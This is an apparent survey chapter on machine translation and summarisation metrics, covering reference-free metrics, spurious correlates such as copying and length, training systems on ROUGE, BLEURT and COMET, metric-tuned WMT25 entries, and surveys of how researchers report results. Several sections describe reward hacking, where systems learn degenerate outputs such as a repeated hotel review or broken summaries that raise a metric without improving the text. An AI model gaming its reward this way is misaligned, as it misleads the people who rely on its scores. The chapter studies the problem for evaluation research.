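The practical objection is that references improve agreement with human ratings, as they did for TASER at WMT25. Gain and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues in which GPT-3.5-Turbo picked the better of two systems 89.1% of the time when given the translation and the reference, and 87.6% when also given the source. Gain and colleagues reply that such models compare texts better within one language than across languages, and that leaving out the source would build the evaluation around this weakness. Their reply is convincing for individual errors of meaning. When the reference is good, matching it and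 matching the source usually lead to the same ranking, so average agreement is weak evidence about the cases where the two conflict.

Dropping the reference also has risks, because a metric can then favor a translation in the wrong language. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) found this in *In the Blind* when they assembled machine-made references for WMT's 2026 evaluation. They had seven models translate 3,277 documents and used reference-free metrics to choose the best version of each. A language-identification program flagged 154 of the chosen translations as being in the wrong language, and about 145 of those were real errors. For Kazakh, 54 of the 198 choices were in the wrong language, nearly always Russian. Subtracting points from flagged candidates removed all 154.

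These metrics were also poor at judging good translations. Among the translations that human raters scored highest at WMT25, MetricX-24 had a correlation of 0.50 with human scores, but a large version of COMETKiwi had a correlation of only 0.07. Even a metric that receives the source may therefore fail to identify the most accurate of several good translations.

### Copying, length and predictability

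Reference-free metrics for summaries and conversations raise a similar question, because a program can predict many human ratings without comparing meanings. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) defines a spurious correlate as a feature that correlates with human ratings in one set of texts but would not in a carefully constructed one. For example, a grammar checker would appear to evaluate conversation very well if the test contained only professional writing and ungrammatical nonsense.

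For summaries, they tested density, the average length of the passages a summary copies from its article. They used two entailment metrics, FactCC and DAE, and the *SummEval* ratings of 16 systems. FactCC's scores correlated at 0.36 with human ratings of faithfulness and at 0.59 with density. DAE's correlations were 0.38 and 0.76.

These correlations don't prove that the metrics relied on copying, because copied text is usually faithful and even a perfect metric would correlate somewhat with density. Durmus and colleagues therefore looked separately at systems that were faithful but copied little, where density doesn't help in judging faithfulness. The table shows how often each method ranked two systems in the same order as the raters did.

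| Method | All pairs of systems | Pairs that copied little |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| Durmus and colleagues' metric | 85.3% | 59.2% |

FactCC and DAE did no better than density across all pairs. They did worse than guessing on systems that copied little, which were the best summarisers of the time and the ones researchers most needed the metrics to evaluate.

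Durmus and colleagues trained their own metric to avoid the shortcut. The network had one output for faithfulness and another that predicted density. Training adjusted the shared part of the network to make density harder to predict, so the faithfulness score had to depend on other features. A version of FactCC built on the same type of network, Electra, scored only 27.7% on the systems that copied little, so the choice of network does not explain the improvement. The improved score of 59.2% is still not far above chance.

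For conversations, Durmus and colleagues tested the length of a reply and its perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. If the model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Neither feature used what the other speaker had said, so a relevant reply and an irrelevant one could score the same. On one of three collections of conversations, a simple combination of the two features agreed with human ratings significantly better than every trained metric tested. On another, it came close to the best trained metric, USL-H, whose scores correlated at 0.496 with human ratings and 0.506 with length.

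Perplexity is a poor measure even of fluency. *Perplexity from PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022) found that short texts tend to have higher perplexity than long ones, and that repeating a passage lowers perplexity. A metric that gives higher scores for low perplexity can therefore rank a rambling, repetitive reply above a short, accurate one.

Durmus and colleagues recommended that anyone who proposes a metric compare it with such simple features. *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems* (2024) made this comparison for summarization metrics, reporting how closely they followed perplexity, length and copying, and how well they agreed with people.

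## Systems trained or tuned to raise a metric

A metric that gives extra credit for length or copying can still rank systems well if nobody has built them to exploit it. But developers often adjust their systems to raise a metric, hoping the text will improve too. The adjustment is automatic and keeps whatever raises the score, so it can turn a small fault in the metric into a large fault in the text.

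### How developers fit a system to a metric

Statistical translation systems of the 2000s, such as Moses, rated each possible translation with a weighted sum of separate measures, called features. One feature might be the probability of the phrase translations, another how natural the English was, and another the number of words. For a source x, a translation y and M features:

total(y) = λ₁ × h₁(x, y) + λ₂ × h₂(x, y) + … + λ_M × h_M(x, y)

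The system outputs the translation with the highest total. In 2003 Franz Josef Och published a method for setting the weights, called minimum error rate training. It looks for the weights that give the best metric score on a set of sentences with reference translations:

best λ = the λ that maximizes BLEU(outputs chosen with λ, references)

A small change to a weight usually leaves every output the same, so BLEU stays constant until an output changes, and then it jumps. Och's method calculates where these jumps occur. If only one weight λ changes, each candidate translation's total score plotted against λ is a straight line. For example, a translation with a total of 3 + λ scores higher than one with 1 + 2λ until the lines cross at λ = 2. The program finds all such crossing points, calculates BLEU for each interval between them, and keeps the best interval. It then translates the sentences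 again, since the new weights may produce new candidates, and repeats the search.

This method sets only a small number of weights, which limits how far it can change the output. A neural system has millions of adjustable numbers. Developers normally train it by maximum likelihood, which means raising the probability of each word of the human-written text y*, given the correct words before it:

L_ML = −Σₜ log p(y*ₜ | y*₁, …, y*ₜ₋₁, x)

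Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, gave two reasons why maximum likelihood training doesn't produce the highest ROUGE scores. In training, the system predicts each word from the correct preceding words, but in use it has to continue from its own, so its mistakes accumulate. Maximum likelihood also gives credit for only one wording, while ROUGE allows some freedom in the order of sentences.

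They therefore used reinforcement learning, which trains a system on scores for its own output. For each article, their system writes one summary ŷ by always taking the most probable next word, and another, yˢ, by drawing words at random according to their probabilities. If r is the ROUGE-L score, the quantity to minimize is:

L_RL = (r(ŷ) − r(yˢ)) × Σₜ log p(yˢₜ | yˢ₁, …, yˢₜ₋₁, x)

If the random summary scores 0.45 and the other scores 0.40, the factor in front is −0.05, and training lowers the loss by making the random summary more probable. If the random summary scores 0.35 instead, training makes it less probable.

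Minimum risk training has the same aim but compares several candidates at once. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, define the risk as the average loss Δ, weighted by the system's own probabilities:

risk = Σ P(y | x) × Δ(y, reference)

Suppose a system gives one translation a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, and the metric scores them 0.6 and 0.9. If the loss is 1 minus the score, the risk is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.31. Swapping the probabilities would lower it to 0.19, so training shifts probability to the second translation. The sum should cover every possible translation, but that is impractical, so Yan and colleagues used 12 candidates per sentence.

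A developer can also leave the system alone and use the metric to choose from a set C of its outputs. Reranking takes the candidate that a reference-free metric Q scores highest:

choice = the y in C that maximizes Q(x, y)

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses a reference-based metric instead, with the other candidates standing in for the missing reference:

choice = the y in C that maximizes the average of metric(y, y′) over the other candidates y′

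Suppose a system produces three versions of the line about the wrist, with "no fracture", "no break" and "a fracture", and picks the one with the highest average ROUGE-1 score against the other two. It picks "no fracture", which shares 8 of its 9 words with each of the others and averages 0.89. The harmless rewording, "no break", and the false report, "a fracture", both average 0.83. If the set had contained "a break" instead of "no break", the system would have picked the false "a fracture", with an average of 0.89.

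### How much of a higher score is real

A simple model shows how choosing by a metric can improve a text and exaggerate the improvement at the same time. Suppose that a candidate's metric score is its true quality plus an unrelated error, and that both follow a normal distribution. Picking the candidate with the highest score then favours high quality and lucky errors alike. On average:

gain in quality = ρ² × gain in score

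Here ρ is the correlation between the metric and true quality among the candidates. If ρ is 0.5, and quality has a standard deviation of 1 point and the metric a standard deviation of 2, taking the best of ten candidates raises the score by about 3.1 points and the quality by about 0.8. Someone who evaluates the text with the same metric will therefore think it improved about four times as much as it did.

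Training can give worse results than this formula predicts, because it changes which texts the system produces. A correlation measured on ordinary translations may not hold for texts that no ordinary system would write. Training can move a system towards such texts if they score highly on the metric.

Optimization is the hardest test of a metric. A challenge set contains only the errors its makers thought of, and a comparison with human ratings covers only the faults of the systems that took part. Training generates huge numbers of texts and repeatedly shifts the system towards those with high scores, so it can expose faults in the metric that nobody suspected.

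### Summarisers trained on ROUGE

Paulus and colleagues trained versions of their summariser on CNN/DailyMail articles with maximum likelihood, with ROUGE-L as the reward, and with a mixture of the two:

L_mixed = γ × L_RL + (1 − γ) × L_ML

They set γ to 0.9984, partly because the two losses differ in size. For 100 test articles, five people then rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance, meaning how well it captured the important parts of the article. The raters saw the article and all its summaries side by side, without knowing which system had written which.

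| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The version trained only to raise ROUGE had the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but the worst human ratings. Its summaries often ended in short, broken sentences. When the researchers used ROUGE-2 as the reward instead, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

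One article was about Jenson Button, a racing driver whose car failed before the Bahrain Grand Prix. The ROUGE-trained model's summary includes "Button has out-qualified. Finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at Bahrain" and ends in a string of full stops and stray words. Button never started the race, and it was Lewis Hamilton who had been beating Rosberg. The summary still got a ROUGE-1 score of 50.0, compared with 41.6 for the summary from the model trained with maximum likelihood and 44.0 for the one from the model trained with a mixture of the two methods.

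Adding maximum likelihood to the training made the summaries readable again, because it favors text that resembles human writing, but they could still be false. In the same example, the summary from the mixed training included "Button was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", which is fluent enough but matches nothing in the article. Neither of the raters' two scales measured accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether the mixed training reduced errors of this kind.

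Scialom and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2019 with a stronger summariser and compared ROUGE with a reward based on question answering. They made the questions by blanking out names in the article. The reward combined ROUGE-L with two measures of how well a model answered the questions from the summary: the word overlap between its answers and the correct ones, and the probability it assigned to the correct answer. One version weighted the three parts equally. Another used weights fitted to the human ratings that Paulus and colleagues had collected. Three English speakers rated the summaries of 50 articles.

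| Reward added to the baseline | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.24 | 37.44 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L | 45.62 | 41.60 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| Question answering, equal weights | 43.36 | 38.33 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| Question answering, fitted weights | 42.71 | 37.94 | 6.96 | 6.21 |

ROUGE-1 rose by more than 3 points, but readability fell by almost 5 and ROUGE-2 fell from 17.78 to 16.30. The summaries usually began well and then turned into nonsense. Every version in this study included some maximum-likelihood training, so combining it with training on the metric doesn't always protect readability. The balance between the two probably matters.

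In the ratings from the earlier study, ROUGE-L had a weak positive rank correlation with readability, 0.13, but this relationship did not hold after training on ROUGE. The probability of a correct answer had a correlation of 0.33 with readability and 0.31 with relevance, and training on it together with ROUGE made the summaries more relevant. The version with the highest relevance rating, 6.80, had also been trained on questions from the test articles, without their reference summaries.

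The better reward had faults too. The formula with fitted weights gave the two question-answering versions in the table nearly equal scores, 136.43 and 136.40, but human raters put them a full point apart in readability.

In a milder case from 2016, Google trained its neural translation system with a mixed objective much like the one Paulus and colleagues later adopted. Reinforcement learning raised the system's BLEU scores, but human ratings did not improve. The system already translated well and the mixed objective kept it fluent, so the result was wasted effort and a misleading score.

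### Translations that score well against any reference

Yan and colleagues tested whether learned metrics, which agree with human raters better than ROUGE does, also make safer rewards. They used systems that translate between English and each of three languages, German, Chinese and Finnish. They first trained each system by maximum likelihood, then continued with minimum risk training on one metric at a time and tracked the others. The translations had probably improved if all the metrics rose, but the training had gone wrong if only the metric used in it did.

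The table shows the changes for English–German when the metric used in training peaked. BARTScore rates a text by the probability a language model assigns to it. A fall of more than 100% means a positive score became negative.

| Metric used in training | Change in that metric | Change in BLEU | Change in COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| COMET | +13.4% | −14.8% | +13.4% |
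| BLEURT | +15.0% | −100% | −435% |
| BARTScore | +92% | −100% | −574% |

The system trained on BLEURT gave almost the same German output for 36% of the test set, regardless of the English source. For 689 of the 3,003 sentences, the output was identical. It means roughly that the hotel's location was excellent and its staff obliging, and it contains a nonsense word, "hilfehilfsbereit". For another 386 sentences, the output differed from this one by a single capital letter.

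BLEURT gives this text a high score against almost any reference. The text scores 0.87 against "123", 0.90 against "a", and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you." Yan and colleagues call such outputs universal translations. BARTScore has them too. A German–English system trained to raise its BARTScore repeated "Mallorca!" over and over.

The hotel text came from the training data, which contained so many similar reviews that the system could easily produce such sentences. BLEURT then rewarded them with high scores. Yan and colleagues suspect that BLEURT's own training on large amounts of artificial data contributed to the fault. For BARTScore, they blame the method itself, because language models assign high probability to simple repetition.

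BLEURT's fault appeared in only some translation directions. In translation into English, training on BLEURT also raised COMET and another learned metric, UniTE. Even for English–German, BLEURT and COMET both rose before the collapse. COMET peaked after 550 training steps and BLEURT after 5,750. A developer who stopped training early could have had a system that scored better on most of the learned metrics, although BLEU and BERTScore had already begun to fall.

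Yan and colleagues tried two remedies. They first combined minimum risk training with maximum likelihood training, as was done for the summariser. When minimum risk training had a weight of 0.4 or 0.6, BLEU and BERTScore stayed stable and the learned metrics rose. They also trained on two metrics together, so that a text had to score well on both. Training on BLEURT and COMET raised COMET and UniTE by about 14.5%, and pairing BLEURT with BERTScore also worked.

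They checked for universal translations by measuring how varied the outputs were. If pᵢ is the share of outputs identical to text i, the entropy is:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ

H, the entropy of a system's outputs, is log₂ 3003, or 11.55, if all 3,003 outputs are different, and lower if some are repeated. It was 6.58 for the system trained only on BLEURT. Training on either pair of metrics brought it back to 11.55, the same as for the human translations.

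The remedies removed the repeated hotel review, but the study included no human ratings. Yan and colleagues judged translations by whether several metrics agreed, and they acknowledge that this method cannot detect a fault that all the metrics share. For the same reason, it is unclear why BLEU fell by 14.8% when COMET was the reward. The system may have learned to use good wordings that differ from the reference, or it may have made errors that COMET and UniTE both miss.

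More recent metrics have similar faults. *Mending the Holes* (2026) collects incorrect translations that MetricX gives good scores, and reports that they lead to reward hacking, in which a system learns to raise its reward without doing the task better.

### Choosing the candidate with the wrong number

Choosing among a system's ordinary outputs produces subtler errors than a repeated hotel review, since every candidate is at least a plausible translation. In 2022, Amrhein and Sennrich used this kind of selection to look for faults in COMET. They had translation systems generate many candidates, chose one by MBR decoding with COMET as the metric, and examined the chosen translations.

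Amrhein and Sennrich found COMET's weakness with numbers and names by using it to choose among candidate translations. Suppose that most candidates say a bridge opened in 1978, but the most fluent one says 1987. If COMET hardly lowers the score for a wrong digit, it can still choose that candidate for its style. Over many sentences, the chosen translations will contain more wrong dates than they would under a metric that checks digits. Yan and colleagues argue that training a system to raise a metric exposes the metric's tendencies more fully than such a case study. But wrong numbers and names are more dangerous in practice, because a fluent sentence with the wrong date can reach a reader unnoticed.

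Other metrics let through other faults, such as the wrong-language translations that reference-free metrics chose for Kanojia and colleagues.

### Metric-tuned systems at WMT25

By 2025 these methods were common in competitions. At WMT25, 11 teams said they used MBR decoding and nine mentioned using quality estimation separately. Other teams used metrics as training rewards. This posed a problem for the organisers, who used some of the same metrics to decide which systems human raters would evaluate.

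Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, combined five scorers for most languages. Two were language-model judges (GPT-4.1 and Command A), and three were learned metrics (MetricX-24, XCOMET-XL and CometKiwi-XL). If a system's average score on one of them is x, its adjusted score is:

z = (x − median of all systems) ÷ (highest score − 25th percentile)

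The organisers averaged the five adjusted scores and rescaled the result so that the best system scored 1. They included language-model judges partly to offset any advantage for systems tuned on learned metrics, but some teams had used the same kind of judge as a reward.

Shy-hunyuan-MT, a translation model with 7 billion parameters, came first in the automatic ranking for all but one of the language pairs that people later rated. Its developers had trained it with rewards from a judge built on DeepSeek V3 and from XCOMET-XXL, a larger relative of one of the five scorers. But Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) reported in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that human raters put Gemini 2.5 Pro in the top group for 14 of 16 language pairs. The table compares the two systems. A range of ranks means the raters' scores did not clearly separate the systems within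 it.

| Language pair | Shy-hunyuan-MT: human score | Human rank | Gemini 2.5 Pro: human score | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Chinese | 88.2 | 2–4 | 83.8 | 6–11 |
| English–Italian | 78.7 | 1–4 | 79.4 | 1–4 |
| English–Japanese | 79.9 | 8–12 | 85.8 | 2–4 |
| English–Icelandic | 63.2 | 5 | 77.6 | 2 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 11–16 | 60.6 | 4 |

The automatic ranking had put Shy-hunyuan-MT first in all five. The separate scores for Egyptian Arabic show where its lead came from:

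| Scorer | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-XL | 0.388 | 0.267 | 0.265 |
| CometKiwi-XL | 0.658 | 0.552 | 0.534 |
| MetricX-24 (0 is best) | −5.7 | −7.6 | −7.8 |
| Command A as judge | 76.3 | 79.5 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 75.0 | 84.5 | 84.1 |
| Human raters | 3.2 | 60.6 | 77.0 |

All three learned metrics ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT above the others, while both judges ranked it below them but still scored it far too high. Many systems wrote standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, including general-purpose models such as Aya Expanse 8B, which human raters gave 2.0, so tuning probably didn't cause the mistake. But tuning on a metric that doesn't penalize the wrong dialect can't teach a system to avoid it, and tuning raised the scores for everything else.

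Laniqo, a system that used both MBR decoding and quality estimation, shows the same gap for a language without this problem. On English–Czech, it had the second-highest XCOMET-XL score, but human raters placed it between 17th and 19th of 20 systems. GPT-4.1 as a judge rated it less favorably than XCOMET-XL did, giving it 69.9 and Gemini 91.5.

Tuned systems also distort evaluations of the metrics. When Lavie and colleagues excluded the tuned systems, those that remained were mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services. The table shows how each scorer's system-level agreement with human raters changed.

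| Scorer | All systems | Without systems that may be metric-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| Candidate-only sentinel | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |

COMET-22 gained 0.06, while BLEU and chrF barely changed. Few developers still tune on string metrics, so BLEU's stability here doesn't show that it would be more reliable if systems were tuned on it. ROUGE, also a string metric, failed badly in the experiments as soon as it became the reward.

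The sentinel gained the most, although developers are unlikely to have tuned systems to it. Like COMET, it was trained on WMT ratings, so tuned systems may have picked up stylistic features that both metrics score highly. But removing systems also changes the mix of those that remain, and fluency may be a better guide to quality among general-purpose models.

Tuning did not necessarily make the systems worse. In 10 language pairs, Shy-hunyuan-MT was the best system in the category for open models of up to 20 billion parameters. On English–Chinese, human raters scored it above Gemini. A researcher who reannotated 40 English–Serbian documents, counting both errors and especially idiomatic passages, placed it in the top three with Gemini and the human translation. No untuned version was evaluated, so the results can't show how much of this success came from tuning on the metrics. But the simple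 model of selection would predict it, because a learned metric often prefers the better of several fluent candidates, and tuning on it brings a real improvement that is smaller than the rise in the score.

### Keeping the tuning metric out of the evaluation

Lavie and colleagues advise developers not to evaluate versions of a system with any metric used in its training. Switching to a different metric only partly solves the problem. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) studied what they call metric interference, the use of the same or related metrics for building and evaluating a system. They found that it strongly distorted the scores of individual translations, even under metrics that nobody had optimized directly. Learned metrics often share training data and similar networks, so a text that exploits one may also exploit others. They propose MINTADJUST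 to correct for this interference when evaluating systems.

Interference can begin before training, when a team uses a metric to choose which example translations its system learns from. This data filtering is one of the two cases that Pombal and colleagues studied. The WMT25 organisers supplied COMETKiwi scores with the recommended training data to help teams filter it, and a larger version of COMETKiwi was one of the five scorers in the automatic ranking. A team could therefore steer its system toward translations that COMETKiwi scores highly without using the metric as a reward.

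*Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) took more precautions. It used COMETKiwi only to choose among candidates, then scored the winners with BLEU, a version of chrF, ReMedy, MetricX and XCOMET, all using reference translations. XCOMET comes from the same family as COMETKiwi, so a gain under XCOMET alone would be weak evidence. A gain under chrF is more independent evidence, but chrF can miss a reversed negation. The study's human ratings are the strongest check, but they cover only English–Japanese, one of its seven language pairs.

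## Surveys of what researchers reported, and the rules that changed

Criticism published in 2006 explained why a higher BLEU score alone is weak evidence of a better translation. To find out whether this changed what translation researchers do, several surveys have counted the metrics and tests used in published papers.

### Translation papers from 2010 to 2020

In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) annotated 769 papers from the main conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics that compared the quality of at least two translation systems. BLEU appeared in 98.8% of the papers, and 74.3% used only BLEU, with no human evaluation. In 2019 and 2020, 82.1% relied on BLEU alone.

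Marie and colleagues counted 108 new alternative metrics from the same decade, but 89% of them never appeared in a translation paper at these conferences other than the one that introduced them. Only chrF and RIBES, the word-order metric of Isozaki and colleagues, appeared in more than two of these papers.

Significance testing also declined. A significance test estimates whether a difference between two scores could be due to the choice of test sentences. The share of papers that included one peaked at 65% in 2011 and fell sharply after 2016. Most authors judged a gain by its size instead, which can be misleading. Marie and colleagues replaced the last sentence of one system's Japanese–English output with a single token repeated 10,000 times. BLEU fell from 25.5 to 18.7, yet the difference was not significant.

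The test they used, the paired bootstrap, draws sentences at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, until it has a new set of the same size. It scores both versions on this set and repeats the process, in this case 1,000 times. With n sentences, the probability that a draw leaves out the damaged one is:

(1 − 1/n)ⁿ ≈ 0.37

In those draws, the two versions are identical, so the original scores higher in only about 63% of draws, well short of the usual 95%.

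A statistically significant difference in BLEU can still favour the wrong system. At WMT 2020, the NiuTrans system beat Tohoku-AIP-NTT by a significant 1.1 BLEU points on Japanese–English, but the two were almost level on chrF, and human raters ranked Tohoku-AIP-NTT first.

Authors also increasingly compared their scores with scores copied from earlier papers. This was rare before 2015, but nearly 40% of papers did it in 2019 and 2020. In those two years, 38.5% of papers claimed that a method was better after comparing systems that had used different data. Even seemingly trivial differences in data can change scores. When Marie and colleagues lowered the length limit for training sentences from 120 tokens to 60, an English–German system lost 4.3 BLEU points.

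In 2019 and 2020, 38 papers (17.4%) combined all these faults. They used only BLEU, ran no significance test, copied scores without using a standard scoring tool, and compared systems that used different data.

### Incomparable scores and SacreBLEU

Copied scores are useful only if both papers calculated BLEU in the same way, and often they did not. The formula leaves several choices open, including how to split a text into tokens. Suppose the reference is "the low-dose scan shows no fracture" and the candidate contradicts it with "the low-dose scan shows a fracture". If "low-dose" counts as one token, 5 of the candidate's 6 tokens match, or 83%. If the program splits it into "low", a hyphen and "dose", 7 of 8 tokens match, and the same candidate scores 88%.

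Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, scored one system's translations in 12 language directions and found that common ways of preparing the text changed the BLEU score by about 1 point on average, and by 1.8 points for German–English, more than many of the gains that papers reported. Adding a second reference translation raised an English–Finnish score from 22.04 to 25.25. Post often could not tell which settings a paper had used, even for influential ones such as the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind current language models.

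Post therefore released SacreBLEU, a program that downloads the standard references itself so that users cannot alter them. It splits the candidate and the reference into tokens by the same fixed rules. It also prints a short code that records every setting, so two scores with the same code are comparable.

SacreBLEU made BLEU scores comparable for anyone who used the program properly. Post made clear that the paper was not about BLEU's shortcomings as a measure of quality, and SacreBLEU does not fix them, so every laboratory that runs it on the false report of a fracture will get the same high score.

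Marie and colleagues found that SacreBLEU was still far from standard in 2020. Some authors compared its scores with scores from other programs, and many left out the code. Even when scores are comparable, authors who copy one from another paper usually can't run a significance test, because the test needs the other system's translations.

### Text generation, and counts up to 2025

In *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam reviewed two decades of criticism and checked 66 papers from 2021 against the practices they recommended. The papers covered text generation, including summarisation and translation. Each percentage excludes papers to which the practice did not apply.

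| Practice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Evaluated with human raters | 73% |
| Used metrics from at least two categories | 57% |
| Gave a reason for the choice of metric | 30% |
| Discussed the method's limitations | 29% |
| Analysed errors or showed failures | 23% |

These papers used human raters much more often than the translation papers did, but about half made untested claims about overall quality in their abstracts. When papers used two categories of metric, one usually measured similarity to a reference and the other measured how varied the outputs were, so neither checked whether the text was true.

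Gehrmann and colleagues distinguish between choosing the best system and finding out how good it is. An average score may be enough for the first, but the second requires someone to look for particular failures, such as invented facts.

The newest counts come from Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* They had three language models extract information from 14,171 conference papers published between 2020 and 2025, and a fourth check the results. They then analysed 3,334 papers on text generation. Among the translation papers, the share that used BLEU fell from 88.6% in 2020 to 61.8% in 2025. In 2025, 39.0% used COMET.

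The 88.6% figure is not comparable with the 98.8% that Marie and colleagues counted by hand, because their survey included only papers that compared translation systems. The decline within the newer survey is better evidence of change, though part of it may reflect a shift in the kinds of papers published. BLEU was still the most common translation metric in 2025.

Metrics designed to detect factual errors remained rare. The survey includes more than 700 papers on summarisation, but only 28 papers used SummaC, one such metric. Authors seldom explained what a score was supposed to show. In a sample of 50 papers that mentioned metrics 183 times, two annotators agreed in only 21% of cases that the paper named the quality being measured. The figure was 12% for BLEU and zero for BERTScore. When a paper does not name the quality, readers cannot tell whether a higher score is meant to show accuracy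 or fluency.

The largest change was the arrival of language-model judges. Fewer than 1% of papers used them before 2023, but 46% did in 2025, more than the 43% that used human raters. Over the whole period, 679 papers used a judge, and 254 of them (37%) compared its judgments with human ones. After adjusting for year, task and conference, Yang and colleagues found that papers with a judge were 1.28 times as likely as others to include human evaluation, so judges had not simply replaced people.

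### Competitions, guidelines and official rankings

WMT has run an annual competition between metrics since 2008. Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2022) used the full title of that year's report, *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task*, to urge researchers to stop using BLEU. They ranked metrics by their average position across 201 comparisons with human ratings, and BLEU came last of the 13 metrics that used a reference. 2022 was also the first year in which nobody entered a new metric based purely on matching words or characters.

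A second result suggests why string metrics had sometimes looked better. Freitag and colleagues checked how often each metric ranked two systems in the same order as each of two groups of raters. The first group, mostly professionals, compared translations with the source. The second group, crowd workers, compared them with a reference.

| Metric | Agreement with raters who saw the source | Agreement with crowd workers who saw the reference |
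|---|---|---|
| MetricX XXL | 86% | 62% |
| COMET-22 | 84% | 63% |
| chrF | 76% | 67% |
| BLEU | 71% | 65% |

Freitag and colleagues concluded that the crowd workers had quickly compared the wording without understanding the texts. If so, string metrics matched their ratings because both rewarded form. The two groups also rated different languages, which may explain part of the reversal.

The advice to replace BLEU with a neural metric does not hold everywhere, as Lavie and colleagues found with COMET-22 at WMT25.

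Marie and colleagues proposed a scoring system for papers, intended for both authors and reviewers. A paper earns one point for each of these:

1. It uses human evaluation or a metric that agrees with people better than BLEU does.
2. It tests the significance of differences between scores.
3. It calculates its own scores, or copies only scores from a tool that makes them comparable.
4. It trains and tests the systems on identical data, unless the method itself depends on particular data.

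By this measure, translation papers got worse over the decade. The rules deal mainly with whether a comparison is fair, so a paper could earn all four points with chrF and a significance test even if its system sometimes translated a diagnosis as its opposite.

Gehrmann and colleagues recommend evaluations that come closer to testing meaning. For summaries, they advise using a learned similarity metric and at least one entailment or question-answering metric. For translation, they recommend a string metric and a learned metric, with expert error annotation if the budget allows. Yang and colleagues add that authors should name the quality each metric measures and check a language-model judge against human judgments separately for each quality.

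People still decide the official ranking of translation systems at WMT, but the organisers have repeatedly changed how they judge the translations. *20 Years of WMT* (Koehn, 2025) lists adequacy and fluency ratings, rankings, 100-point scores and error marking. In August 2025, Kocmi and colleagues published the automatic ranking early so that teams could write their papers. They warned that it might favour systems that had used metrics to choose their output, and said the human ranking would replace it.

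### Why BLEU persisted

Cost is the simplest reason to use BLEU. Once a test set has a reference, BLEU is practically free, takes seconds and gives the same result every time. Professional raters are expensive, and a learned metric requires a large neural network. Many older datasets also have only a single reference, which makes matching words the obvious way to use them.

Marie and colleagues suspect that researchers keep using BLEU partly because it lets them compare their results with earlier papers, and partly because they feel they know what a one-point difference means. Both advantages are weaker than they seem, since scores from different papers were often incomparable and the size of a difference is a poor guide to its reliability.

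Reviewers reinforced the habit of using standard metrics and datasets. Marie and colleagues cite a 2017 conference review in which the reviewer was suspicious of a paper because it reported METEOR, a metric that recognises synonyms, but not BLEU. Gehrmann and colleagues write that reviewers may similarly doubt a result if it doesn't use the standard dataset, even if that dataset has known flaws. An author who changes methods before others do therefore risks rejection, while the benefit goes mostly to the field.

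Many languages had no good replacement for the older metrics. Gehrmann and colleagues noted in 2022 that, outside translation, nearly all the newer metrics worked only for English. Even in translation, learned metrics depend on ratings that few languages have, as the WMT25 results for African languages showed.

There is also a good case for keeping a string metric as a check that takes little compute, because it is not trained on human ratings and so is unlikely to share a learned metric's faults. For example, BLEU fell to zero when Yan and colleagues' system began repeating the hotel review that BLEURT rewarded. chrF is usually a better choice than BLEU, because it does not depend on how a program splits text into words, and it ranked above BLEU at both WMT22 and WMT25.

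A sudden drop in chrF or BLEU is a reason to read the translations, but not to reject the system. *12 Critical Flaws of BLEU*, a review of 37 studies, describes an experiment in which Freitag and colleagues optimised translations for BLEURT. BLEU fell by 8.9 points, yet human raters found the translations significantly better.

### Weak evidence and false results

The surveys show how researchers supported their claims, but not which claims were false. Marie and colleagues accept that a paper's conclusion may be right even if its evaluation was flawed, so their figure of 74.3% is only the share of papers with weak evidence.

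BLEU's average accuracy in a study such as Microsoft's can't tell us how many published results are false, because the system pairs in that study were not a sample of published comparisons. Researchers mostly publish gains, many of them small, so the error rate in papers could be quite different.

The same review of 37 studies cites a 2015 paper by Tan and colleagues, whose system scored much higher on BLEU than the baseline, although human raters judged its translations to be worse. A researcher who relied on BLEU would have mistakenly accepted that system and rejected the one optimised for BLEURT.

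To check whether a particular gain was real, someone would have to rate the original translations or summaries, or generate them again. Gehrmann and colleagues checked 65 papers for released outputs and found that only two had released their systems' output on the test set.

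## Language-model judges tested on fixed answers

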